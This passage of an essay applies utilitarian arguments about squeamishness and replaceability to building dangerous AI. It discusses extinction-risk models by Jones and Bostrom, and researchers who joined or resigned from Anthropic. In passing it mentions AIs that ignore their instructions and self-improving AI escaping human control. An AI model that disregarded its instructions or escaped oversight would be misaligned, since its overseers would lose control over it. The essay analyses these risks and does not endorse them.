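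Participants also voted for one of two people to look after a donation to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money. After adjusting for voters' backgrounds and their own views on the policies, Everett and colleagues estimated that only 21% would choose the person who favoured the sacrifice. Support for a person who cared equally about foreigners was 50%, so that view made no difference to the vote. People therefore distrust utilitarians for being willing to harm some people to help others, but do not seem to mind their concern for everyone's welfare.

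But people may simply trust those who agree with them. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, gave 930 Americans versions of a story about gas leaking into a hospital ward. A doctor can save the patients by venting the gas into a room where it will harm one soldier. Participants who approved of this sent about 2.7 more of their ten credits to a partner who also approved than to one who didn't. Participants who disapproved sent about 1.5 more to a partner who shared their view. Most participants approved, so participants as a whole trusted the utilitarian partners more.

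Everett, Pizarro and Crockett had considered this explanation and rejected it, because in the footbridge case people who approved of pushing mostly trusted both partners equally. Bostyn and colleagues point out that Everett's later studies did find people favouring partners who agreed with them. Their own main experiment used variations on only one story, but they found the same pattern in a smaller study that included the footbridge case. If they are right, people would distrust a tough sheriff mainly where most people think framing an innocent man is wrong, and a town of convinced act-utilitarians might distrust the squeamish sheriff instead.

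A more recent experiment, *The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (2025), measured trust by how much people invested in a partner before and after seeing someone else's moral judgement. Two groups started with almost the same investment, 5.94 and 5.79 tokens on average. The first group invested 3.73 after seeing a utilitarian judgement, while the second invested 6.89 after seeing a non-utilitarian one. So the utilitarian judgement reduced trust by more than the non-utilitarian one increased it.

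People don't seem to admire refusal merely because it means doing nothing. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes four studies in which Americans thought of someone they considered morally exceptional and guessed how that person would answer a set of dilemmas. They expected that person to be especially sensitive to moral norms, but not especially inclined to avoid acting. How much the person cared about consequences also made little difference.

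All these experiments measure how trustworthy people seem, while Smart worried about how a tough man would actually behave. Approving of sacrifice is linked to antisocial traits, which gives his worry some support, but the link is weak. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* compared reputation with behaviour, using real money. Players trusted partners who refused to drop the stranger through the trapdoor more than partners who approved, but the refusers did not return more. In a *Correction*, Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2019) give the average amounts players sent as 57.7% and 69.2%, and the higher figure is presumably what they sent to refusers. An earlier study had found the same gap between reputation and behaviour with imaginary money. But when four people could each contribute to a common fund, those who refused the sacrifice did cooperate more.

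A utilitarian may value a reputation for squeamishness even if it is partly undeserved, because people cooperate more easily when they trust each other. But trusting the wrong person can do harm. If a town chose its sheriff because he said he would not push a stranger off a footbridge, it might get a man who would never frame anyone for the public good but who was no less likely than his rival to keep money entrusted to him.

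## The expected-value case for building dangerous AI and the reluctance to accept it

Several writers have calculated how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of very advanced AI. Their answers range from no risk to more than 90%, depending on what they assume about wealth, medicine and future generations. Many people recoil from such a gamble whatever the result of the calculation, much as Jim recoils from the captain's offer. But Jim would kill one man to save nineteen others, whereas anyone who builds a dangerous AI endangers the same people he hopes to help, himself included. Jim also knows what will happen if he refuses, while nobody knows how likely an advanced AI is to kill everyone, or how much good it would do if it didn't.

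### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagined an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, about five times as fast as the American economy has grown over the past 150 years. Each year it is used, it has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones asked how long people should keep the AI running. He made up the risk figure to show how the trade-off works.

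Write g for the growth rate, δ for the yearly chance of extinction, and v for the value of a year of life, counted in years of average spending. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g

Economists estimate the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and the average American spends about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. A 1% chance of extinction is then as bad as losing 6% of a year's spending. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should switch the AI on. If the chance of extinction is 2% a year, it is as bad as losing 12%, and they should leave it off.

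As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to having extra money, so v rises. In the 1% case, they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being (log utility), people should carry on for 40 years, by which time they will be 55 times as rich but will have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. Economists often assume that extra money matters less to the rich than log utility implies. On one common assumption, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

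On that assumption, if an average life today is worth 6 units of well-being a year, no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Jones used this limit to work out what one-time risk of extinction would be acceptable in return for an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once. If incomes would otherwise stand still, going from 6 to 7 would justify a one-in-seven risk. But incomes would probably keep growing by about 2% a year without the AI, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

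Longer lives make a much bigger difference. Jones supposed that a successful AI might also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. These are the largest single risks of extinction that his model accepts:

| How fast extra money loses its value | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and doubled lifespans |
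|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| Faster still | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

Jones thought it unappealing that someone with log utility would accept almost any risk for infinite wealth. He did not claim to have settled whether to shut AI down, and he noted that his model left out spending on safety and waiting until the risk was lower. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pausing. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code and reported that under some assumptions the best choice is to pause for a while.

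### Bostrom on people now alive

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) surprised some readers because the philosopher had done much to draw attention to the danger that AI might wipe out humanity. In it, he asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette as others had, because ageing, disease and other misfortunes already kill about 170,000 people a day.

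In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A superintelligence might develop treatments that keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then die at a rate of about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching now gives people a longer life on average than never launching if

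(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33%. The result also assumes that people care as much about a year in the distant future as about next year. If they discount each future year by 3%, the rate Bostrom treats as medium, the cutoff falls to about 44%.

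Bostrom then asks how long to wait if researchers can make AI safer in the meantime. Let p be the risk today, r the rate at which it falls, m₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The wait that gives people the most years on average is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

or no wait at all if this comes out negative. For example, the formula gives these waits:

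| Yearly cut in the risk | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits are worthwhile when safety research goes at a moderate pace. If it goes very slowly, waiting isn't worth the deaths that happen in the meantime, and if it goes very fast, people don't need to wait long.

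Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself instead of weaker versions. He expects the fastest progress in the first weeks or months. In short, his advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before putting it to full use. In another model, the developers test the system repeatedly during the pause, launching sooner if it passes and later if it fails. He assumes that such tests can usually identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

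### Ten years of waiting

In a simpler example, people have 40 years left and a successful AI would give them 1,000. If they must launch it now or never, launching gives them more years on average as long as the chance that it kills them is below 96%, since a 4% chance of 1,000 years averages out to 40.

Now suppose the risk today is 20%, and people can wait ten years for a safer launch. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people will die in that time, or 7.5% of the world's population. Launching now gives each person an 80% chance of the long life. If waiting reduces the risk to x, the chance becomes 92.5% × (1 − x), which is better than 80% if x is below about 13.5%. So people now alive should wait if ten years of research will cut the risk by about a third.

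Bostrom's formula gives a very different answer because it assumes that 2.5% of people die every year. He chose this rate because it gives people an average of 40 more years. But it assumes young people die as often as old ones, and it implies that 22% of people will die within ten years. Only 78% would live to see a launch delayed that long, so launching now at a 20% risk would be better even if research removed the danger completely. The real death rate is currently less than a third of Bostrom's. If we put 0.75% a year into his formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to about eleven years. That is a little too long, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but Bostrom's short waits clearly depend heavily on the death rate he chose.

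The example also treats success as certain to bring 1,000 good years and failure as certain to kill everybody at once. It leaves out the years people enjoy while they wait, and counting them would raise the 13.5% to about 14.5%. Finally, it assumes that somebody can choose the date, although other developers may go ahead anyway.

Its largest omission is everyone who hasn't been born. Suppose that a trillion more people will live if humanity survives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point then saves ten billion future lives on average, about sixteen times the 620 million who die during the wait. A cut of about 0.06 points would be enough to break even. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely, but in the new paper he leaves future generations for later work. Waiting achieves nothing, however, if it only postpones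 the danger, or if an engineered plague is just as likely to wipe people out in the meantime.

Jones found that caring more about the future can also make people accept more risk, because future generations would live longer too and there is more to gain. In his model with infinite wealth and doubled lifespans, valuing the future more highly raised the acceptable risk from 30% to 91% under one assumption about money. But the choice in this model is between using the AI now and never using it. If people can wait for a safer one, later generations get their long lives either way, and the case for hurrying rests mainly on people who would die before it arrives.

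In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) noticed the same division. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he worried that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more.

### Smart on ultra-intelligent machines and the far future

Smart raised some of these problems in 1973. He thought a utilitarian could usually ignore the remote effects of an act, because they die away like ripples on a pond. A man deciding whether to seduce his neighbour's wife needn't ask whether one of their descendants will be a great benefactor, since a descendant is just as likely to do great harm. But a statesman considering starting a nuclear war must take into account effects perhaps millions of years ahead, if there is even a small chance that the war will destroy the human race. Smart thought the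 same about flights to other planets that might expose people to germs they have no immunity to.

He then listed inventions that might raise dramatic moral problems, including a way to prolong life indefinitely and a machine more intelligent than any human, which could design a still more intelligent one. He asked how much the machine's own happiness should count if it was conscious, and he compared a utilitarian who cared only about his own species to someone who cares only about his tribe. He didn't discuss whether the machine might kill anyone. His question still affects the calculations, because Jones and Bostrom both treat extinction as the end of everything worth counting. If happy machines survived us, a utilitarian of Smart's kind might think something very valuable remained.

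Smart saw no reason why future generations should matter less than present ones. He thought they should count even though they will only probably exist, just as we would take account of people who probably lived on an unexplored island before testing bombs on it. On this view, the risk to future people is a strong reason to wait before building dangerous AI.

Both sides could quote Smart's remark about tyrants, that one would have to be mad to make great sacrifices for such an uncertain future. Launching AI at a 20% risk stakes eight billion lives on medicine that nobody has invented, while waiting lets hundreds of millions die for the sake of people who may never exist. If technology is as hard to predict as Smart thought, then the promised lifespans and the forecast that ten more years will make AI safe are both hard to trust.

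### Accusations against the cautious

Public critics of caution often describe it as a weakness or a wrong, but they rarely present a calculation. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology, writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved "is a form of murder". He calls the Precautionary Principle, the idea that one should hold back innovations that might do serious harm, "deeply immoral". He also praises bravery and "leaps into the unknown", and says that people who fear technology suffer from a kind of resentment.

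Calling people murderers for refusing to build AI that could save lives makes sense only on something like negative responsibility, the view that we are as responsible for deaths we fail to prevent as for deaths we cause. But anyone who accepts that view must also hold developers responsible for the people their AI kills. They then have to compare the number of deaths from building the AI with the number from not building it, and calling one side murderers doesn't help them do that.

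J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, came closer to an accusation of squeamishness at a summit in Paris in February 2025. According to Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he told the delegates that gatherings like theirs were often "too self-conscious, too risk averse" and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. His main target was regulation, and he suspected that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. Hodges's *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025) also quotes him as saying he didn't mean that all safety concerns should "go out the window".

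Such accusations continued in 2026, including in the title of *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026). Other critics questioned the motives of AI companies whose leaders were calling for a coordinated slowdown. According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), they suspected the companies of advertising their products' power or trying to get competitors banned. Alexander replies that many of these leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control.

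That survey makes it hard to dismiss the fear as ignorance or salesmanship, but it doesn't settle whether the risk is worth taking. If the chance of extinction were 10%, the risk would be worth taking in all of Jones's models where lifespans double, but not in most of those where lifespans stay the same.

### What the calculation may leave out

Someone who distrusts these calculations without being able to say why may have noticed that they omit something, perhaps consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably help. The captives beg Jim to accept the captain's offer, but nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree first, though he doesn't demand unanimity,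 since that would amount to a ban.

Consent matters more because people have different amounts to lose. Suppose a superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. A woman with 5 years left would gain on average from a launch with any risk of death below 80%, while a student with 60 years left should refuse any risk above 25%. A launch at a 50% risk would help her at his expense. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict, but argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor usually have less to lose and more to gain.

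A utilitarian can reply that waiting also affects people without their consent. Someone dying of cancer might accept almost any risk for a cure, but the majority could make her wait. Most people think that exposing someone to a new danger requires stronger permission than leaving him in an old one. Utilitarians deny that this distinction matters in itself, so the argument about consent depends on the dispute over negative responsibility.

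The calculations may also not reflect what people want. Häggström thinks an ordinary person would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. He allows for this, but the adjustment he treats as typical would lower the 96% cutoff in the example only to about 91%. His calculations also leave out concern for the unborn. A grandmother might accept a large risk to her own last years but still object to one that could prevent her grandchildren from having children.

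The model may also be wrong. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that a successful AI would give people 1,000 years, and that otherwise they would have their usual 40. The average is then 49.6 years, so by this calculation a 19% risk of killing everyone would be acceptable because of a 1% guess about future medicine. It seems reasonable not to trust the method with such uncertain guesses, particularly as nobody has any experience with superintelligence to correct them. But the guesses could be wrong in either direction, and somebody who rejects the method still has to decide what to do.

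When Bostrom posted his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence: Mundane Considerations for Existing People* on the forum LessWrong, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said that other important factors would affect the best date. One reader still feared that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed, and described it as a correct calculation that assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems. Someone replied in the same discussion that the interests of existing people might be one part of a more complicated moral view, and so were worth studying separately.

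Of the things omitted, the option to wait helps the reluctant most. Jim can't postpone his choice, but people who reject a 20% risk today can still accept a lower one later. In the ten-year example, they would be right to wait if research could bring the risk below 13.5%, even if the calculation counts only people now alive. Their reluctance would then have the same effect as Jim's asking the captain to repeat his terms.

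But Bostrom lists many dangers of waiting. Work might move to secret or military laboratories, or to less cooperative countries. Computers might improve so much during a pause that AI advances explosively afterward. A pause that came too early might also discredit the people who called for it, making it harder for them to get another when it mattered. So someone who is reluctant to launch now still has to show that waiting will make the eventual launch safer.

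### Preferring things as they are

Reluctance may be a bias towards the world people already know. Few people are horrified by 170,000 deaths a day, because people have always died of age and disease. When they consider the danger AI would add, they overlook the deaths it might prevent.

One test for this bias is to imagine that people already live for 1,000 years because a machine looks after their health. Engineers discover that it has a 20% chance of killing everyone tomorrow, but that if it doesn't, it will be safe forever. They can remove the risk only by destroying the machine, which would leave everyone with about 40 years to live. Someone who would keep this machine, but would never build one with the same risk and benefits, seems to prefer whatever they already have.

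He might reply that people in the imagined world have made plans for centuries, so they would lose more by losing the machine than we would by never having it, or that it is worse to create a danger than to live with one. These replies may explain some of the difference, but hardly the difference between 40 years and an average of 800. A better reply is that in the real world he can wait for a safer machine, whereas the engineers have to decide today. That would justify delay but not permanent refusal.

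Bostrom worries that a delay could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. He compares this to a swimmer who means to go in but balks at the cold water. Ordinary impatience would explain the swimmer's behaviour only if he discounted the future by about 50% a minute. A government might similarly think "not today" every time the date for launching a superintelligence came round. Even if nobody changed their mind, the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and their successors might feel the same.

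Preferring the status quo isn't always a bias, however, because people who wait can still launch next year, while nobody can undo a launch that kills everybody. It makes sense to accept some loss to keep that choice open. But the loss falls on the people who die during the wait, and their deaths are irreversible too.

### When the feeling is too weak

A utilitarian who counts future generations might think that people aren't reluctant enough to build dangerous AI. Nobody can feel eight billion times as much horror at the death of everyone as at the death of one person. If a trillion people could live after us, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion future lives, which is more than the number of people alive today. On this view, someone unmoved by a 1% risk feels far too little, and telling him to get over his squeamishness would make his judgment worse.

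Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. He notes that many people feel these are not equally bad, and that accounting for this feeling could lower the acceptable risks. A utilitarian like Smart can defend the feeling on the grounds that survivors of a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity could rebuild and have descendants, while extinction would leave nobody to do so.

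People are just as bad at feeling the harm of delay. The 620 million people who would die during a ten-year wait outnumber the population of the European Union, but they would die in hospitals and at home, causing no particular alarm. If our feelings matched the numbers, we would find both extinction and delay much more terrible than we do. Which seemed worse would depend on how much the wait reduced the risk of extinction and on whether we counted people who haven't been born.

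## Refusing AI work that someone else would do

Someone who thinks gambling on superintelligence is a mistake may still get a job offer from a company trying to build it. She can't stop the project by declining, and the company will probably hire someone else, who may worry less about the danger. The older chemist made much the same argument to George, and a utilitarian who told George to take the weapons job may well tell her to accept.

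### MacAskill on replaceability

This argument depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if one refused it. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. Such jobs are competitive, so if she turned it down, a slightly less efficient doctor would take her place and save nine. Sophie therefore saves only one extra life a week by taking the job.

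MacAskill argues that Sophie would usually do more good by earning a high salary and giving most of it away. He thinks this can be true even in a "morally controversial" career, such as engineering for a petrochemical company. If Sophie refuses that job, whoever takes it instead will cause at least as much pollution and probably give less to charity. So accepting it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. MacAskill compares her to Jim, whose captive would have died anyway.

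He does not defend becoming a hit man or a concentration camp guard, however high the salary. But he thinks it can be right to work for an immoral organisation. His example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews.

### A sum for an AI researcher

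Suppose a researcher would do 2 units of good at an AI company through careful work that her replacement wouldn't do. She would also speed the company up, and all the speeding-up that comes from her post does 10 units of harm. If r is the share of it that would happen without her, joining is worth

2 − (1 − r) × 10

If r is 90%, she adds 1 unit of harm and joining is worth +1. If r is 70%, she adds 3 units and joining is worth −1. She breaks even at 80%. To tell 70% from 90%, she would have to know whom the company would hire instead, how good that person is and how long the post would stay empty. She is unlikely to know any of this, and if she wants the job she may be tempted to assume 90%.

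The harm also depends on her role. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour may speed the company up much less than someone who invents better ways to train them. If the harm is 4 units instead of 10, she breaks even when r is 50%.

A replacement might also do some of the good. If the next applicant would do half of her careful work, she adds only 1 unit of good, and r must be above 90%. So the case for joining is strongest when the replacement would speed the company up almost as much as she would but do much less to make its AI safe.

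Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that the replacement would have left another job, which somebody else would then have filled, and so on. If our researcher joins, the less careful applicant may go to a rival AI company and speed up its work. Some of the harm that seemed certain to happen anyway would then happen only because our researcher joined.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Todd founded, later decided that it had overstated the importance of replaceability. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) advises people to distrust such arguments without a much more detailed analysis, and adds that anyone who suits a job well is probably not especially replaceable. This is a problem for a brilliant researcher who wants to join an AI company because she would be so useful there, since her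 refusal might also slow the company down more than most people's would.

Many people acting together are harder to replace than one. Suppose r is 90% when one researcher refuses but falls to 50% when a thousand do, because the companies run out of good applicants. Each researcher, considering only her own choice, calculates that joining does 1 unit of net good. But if all thousand join, they do 2,000 units of good and 5,000 of extra harm. An act-utilitarian can reply that each should decide based on what the others will actually do. That is reasonable advice for someone acting alone, but less so for people who know one another and could agree to refuse together.

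### How her position differs from George's

George has better information than the AI researcher because the older chemist knows George's rival. An AI researcher usually knows only that many people have applied.

Far more may depend on her choice. If an AI could kill everyone, changing the chance of that by one in a million would change the expected number of deaths by 8,000, counting only people now alive. Knowing whether she would raise or lower the risk is therefore much more important, but it is no easier to find out.

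George is poor and needs the money to support his family, which gives him a good reason to accept the job. An AI researcher can usually earn a good living elsewhere, but may become extremely rich by staying. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the 5,300 employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held shares worth an estimated $232 billion when it went public in November 2026. Divided equally, that would be about $44 million each. A fortune that large is mainly a reason for the researcher to distrust her own calculation of the consequences.

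George would also protect people by being slow at his job, whereas an AI safety researcher has to be good at hers. A company can sell a well-behaved model more easily than a dangerous one, so her success may help pay for the next, more powerful system.

On the other hand, George's laboratory designs things to kill people, while she hopes that her company's AI will never hurt anybody. MacAskill thinks this difference matters. He compares harm that one foresees but doesn't intend to civilian deaths when an air force bombs a munitions factory to shorten a war. He thinks only a much larger benefit can justify such harm, and doesn't think it right to cause 100 such deaths to save 101 people. If he is right, a net benefit of only +1 may not justify joining.

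MacAskill grants, for the sake of argument, that George's integrity gives him a strong reason to refuse. But he thinks a commitment can rest on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the thought of working for a petrochemical company only because people who do so normally make climate change worse. If she could reduce it by taking the job and giving away her salary, integrity would require her to change her mind. MacAskill's model is Friedrich Engels, who worked in a job he hated at a capitalist firm to support Karl Marx.

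Somebody who refuses AI work only to prevent a catastrophe should take seriously the argument that others will do the work anyway. The argument has less force if she also thinks that nobody may expose the whole world to such a danger without its agreement, because that objection to taking part still applies when others go ahead.

The arithmetic also has a bias. In a reply to MacAskill, the Oxford Uehiro Centre observes that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do, while the harm feels less personal because they share responsibility for it with colleagues. The researcher may therefore credit herself with every accident she prevents but attribute the company's speed to everyone who works there.

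### Two people who joined

In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent nearly seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained why he was going to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He agreed with much of what the company's critics say. He saw a double-digit percentage chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future, and thought Anthropic itself might cause the disaster. He also thought that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the medical and economic benefits did not justify the risk. The only viable justification for trying, he thought, was that someone else might build it anyway.

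Carlsmith still judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked. The company can study dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models, share what it finds and support sensible regulation. He also thought one person's work there could be worthwhile even if the company was harmful overall.

He granted that a person who joins a harmful organisation should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it does. He also acknowledged that Anthropic already employs so many safety researchers that they may all make the same mistakes, that his colleagues and his shares might distort his judgement, and that outsiders might trust the company more because he had joined it. He doubted how much his particular job would help, since the worst danger may come from AIs that ignore their instructions, however well written. He said that if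 he came to think he had made a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and also moved to Anthropic, was more confident when Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. He accepted that with something like littering, people should ask what would happen if everyone who thinks as they do acted the same way. But he denied that AI companies all secretly want to slow down. He said too many of the people involved don't believe in the danger or don't care about it, and that they would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew and would find it easier to recruit. He expected only "a slight slowing down" if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, and he thought losing their safety work would outweigh it.

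Karnofsky believes that r in the sum stays high even when a large group refuses. He said a leading company can reduce the danger by inventing safety measures cheap enough for others to copy, by attracting staff through responsible behavior so that its rivals have to improve, and by telling the world what the newest models can do. His wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, so he has a large financial stake in its success, but that doesn't show that his estimate is wrong.

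Later events count partly against it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers, called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that he favoured voluntary steps to slow down, as well as binding rules. So some of those in charge would also like to go more slowly. But OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model only days before Pachocki wrote this, and people in charge can want everyone to slow down while carrying on until others do.

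### Three ways of refusing

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until he resigned in February 2026. In his letter to colleagues, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the company, how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", and that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. He said the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, not just from AI. He wanted to act with integrity and hoped to study poetry and devote himself to "courageous speech".

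Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked Sharma's letter for its vagueness and ended by wishing him luck. Gizmodo had half expected him to expose what he had seen inside the company or campaign against reckless uses of AI, and found his choice of a poetry degree comical. This is close to an accusation of moral self-indulgence. Sharma does write a good deal in the letter about his values and little about how his leaving would make anyone safer. A utilitarian could add that he had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, so the good lost by his leaving may outweigh the harm it prevented.

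But a resignation letter to colleagues is a natural place to talk about oneself, and Sharma did not claim that leaving would reduce the danger. If he had stopped believing in the work, he was in the position that Williams thought a utilitarian could not properly describe. A utilitarian would count the defences he might have built, and perhaps his unhappiness, but would give no separate weight to whether the work was still his own.

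Jacob Coxon refused more publicly. He resigned in September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they think no rival would be as responsible. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

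This is a good reply to the argument from replaceability, because the sum leaves out any good done by speaking out. Coxon's research is easier to replace than his testimony. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his post had over 115 million views within days. According to Nolan, two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed some of what Coxon had said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. If Coxon did more than 1 unit of good by speaking out as he left, refusing would be better than joining even when r is 90%.

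Hubinger's reply also shows that people can say such things without resigning. Coxon's departure may have made his warning more believable, but he could resign only once, and he can no longer influence the company from inside. Fortune (2026) said his message was less valuable than it could have been, partly because he addressed his main appeal to other AI researchers.

Refusers can also organise. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a protest by more than 100 people outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on November 19, the day its shares began trading. The protesters, whom Coxon addressed, demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction. A ban would also apply to anyone who replaced a refuser, so nobody could answer the protesters by saying that someone else would do the work.

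### Whose self-image

Coxon gave up a lot by refusing, since he left two months before he would have received any of his shares. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. This makes it harder to accuse him of acting for personal gain, though fame can also be a reward.

People who join have the opposite problem, because what they say is best for the world may also make them rich. Carlsmith, who discussed this openly, decided to accept shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own and his family's security, and said he might give up the shares later. One critic replied that a person who helps decide how a dangerous AI should behave should not stand to lose a lot of money if the answer is to stop.

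However, a joiner could be morally self-indulgent without being greedy. He may enjoy being the one responsible person in a reckless industry, who understands the danger and is strong enough to work on it anyway.

One way to test this is to imagine the joiner learning that the next applicant is just as careful as he is. If he wants the work to be safe, he should be relieved, since he can now do something useful elsewhere. If he feels robbed of his part in history, he was probably thinking too much about himself. A refuser might imagine learning that a job he turned down would have made a disaster less likely. He might still think he was right to refuse, but the news should trouble him. If his only thought is that his conscience is clear, he is much like Glover's second Jim.

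### A company that won't stop alone

Anthropic defends its existence with a similar argument. Seven former employees of OpenAI founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology in the hands of authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast would be reckless. He said the company had looked for "a middle way" of building carefully and succeeding commercially.

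Anthropic once promised to pause under certain conditions whatever its competitors did, but it removed that promise from its safety policy in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". According to Fortune (2026), the new policy commits the company to openness and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, but binds it much less than the old one did. In June the company said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* points out that wanting the option is different from asking anyone to use it.

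Kaplan's remark applies the replaceability argument to a company instead of an employee. The argument is probably weaker for a leading company, which brings new investors into the field and puts pressure on its rivals, and so may be responsible for a larger share of the acceleration. Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that other companies might take fewer risks if a leading competitor dropped out. Karnofsky thought most of the slowdown would come from having fewer people doing the work, but neither had any way to test this.

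Every company that thinks its rivals are less careful can also make this argument, but at most one of them can be right about its rivals. The others would be speeding up a dangerous technology because they had misjudged themselves.

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", has weakened its safety pledges, and is "not a safe AI company". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the signatories ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within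 a week.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said the signatories all saw the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". He was accusing the company of the kind of self-flattery a critic might suspect in someone who joins it. The warning is fair, but whether Anthropic makes the world safer depends on what it does and what its rivals would do without it. People who disagree about almost everything else could sign the statement without agreeing on that.

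Later that month, an Anthropic spokesperson responded to critics by telling Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that careful development can succeed commercially. Amodei had already promised at the share launch that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not yield to business or political pressure. Taken literally, this is a promise to wait even if nobody else does, which is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's reason for dropping the old commitments. The promise also lets the company decide when it is confident enough.

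### Whether restraint would calm the race

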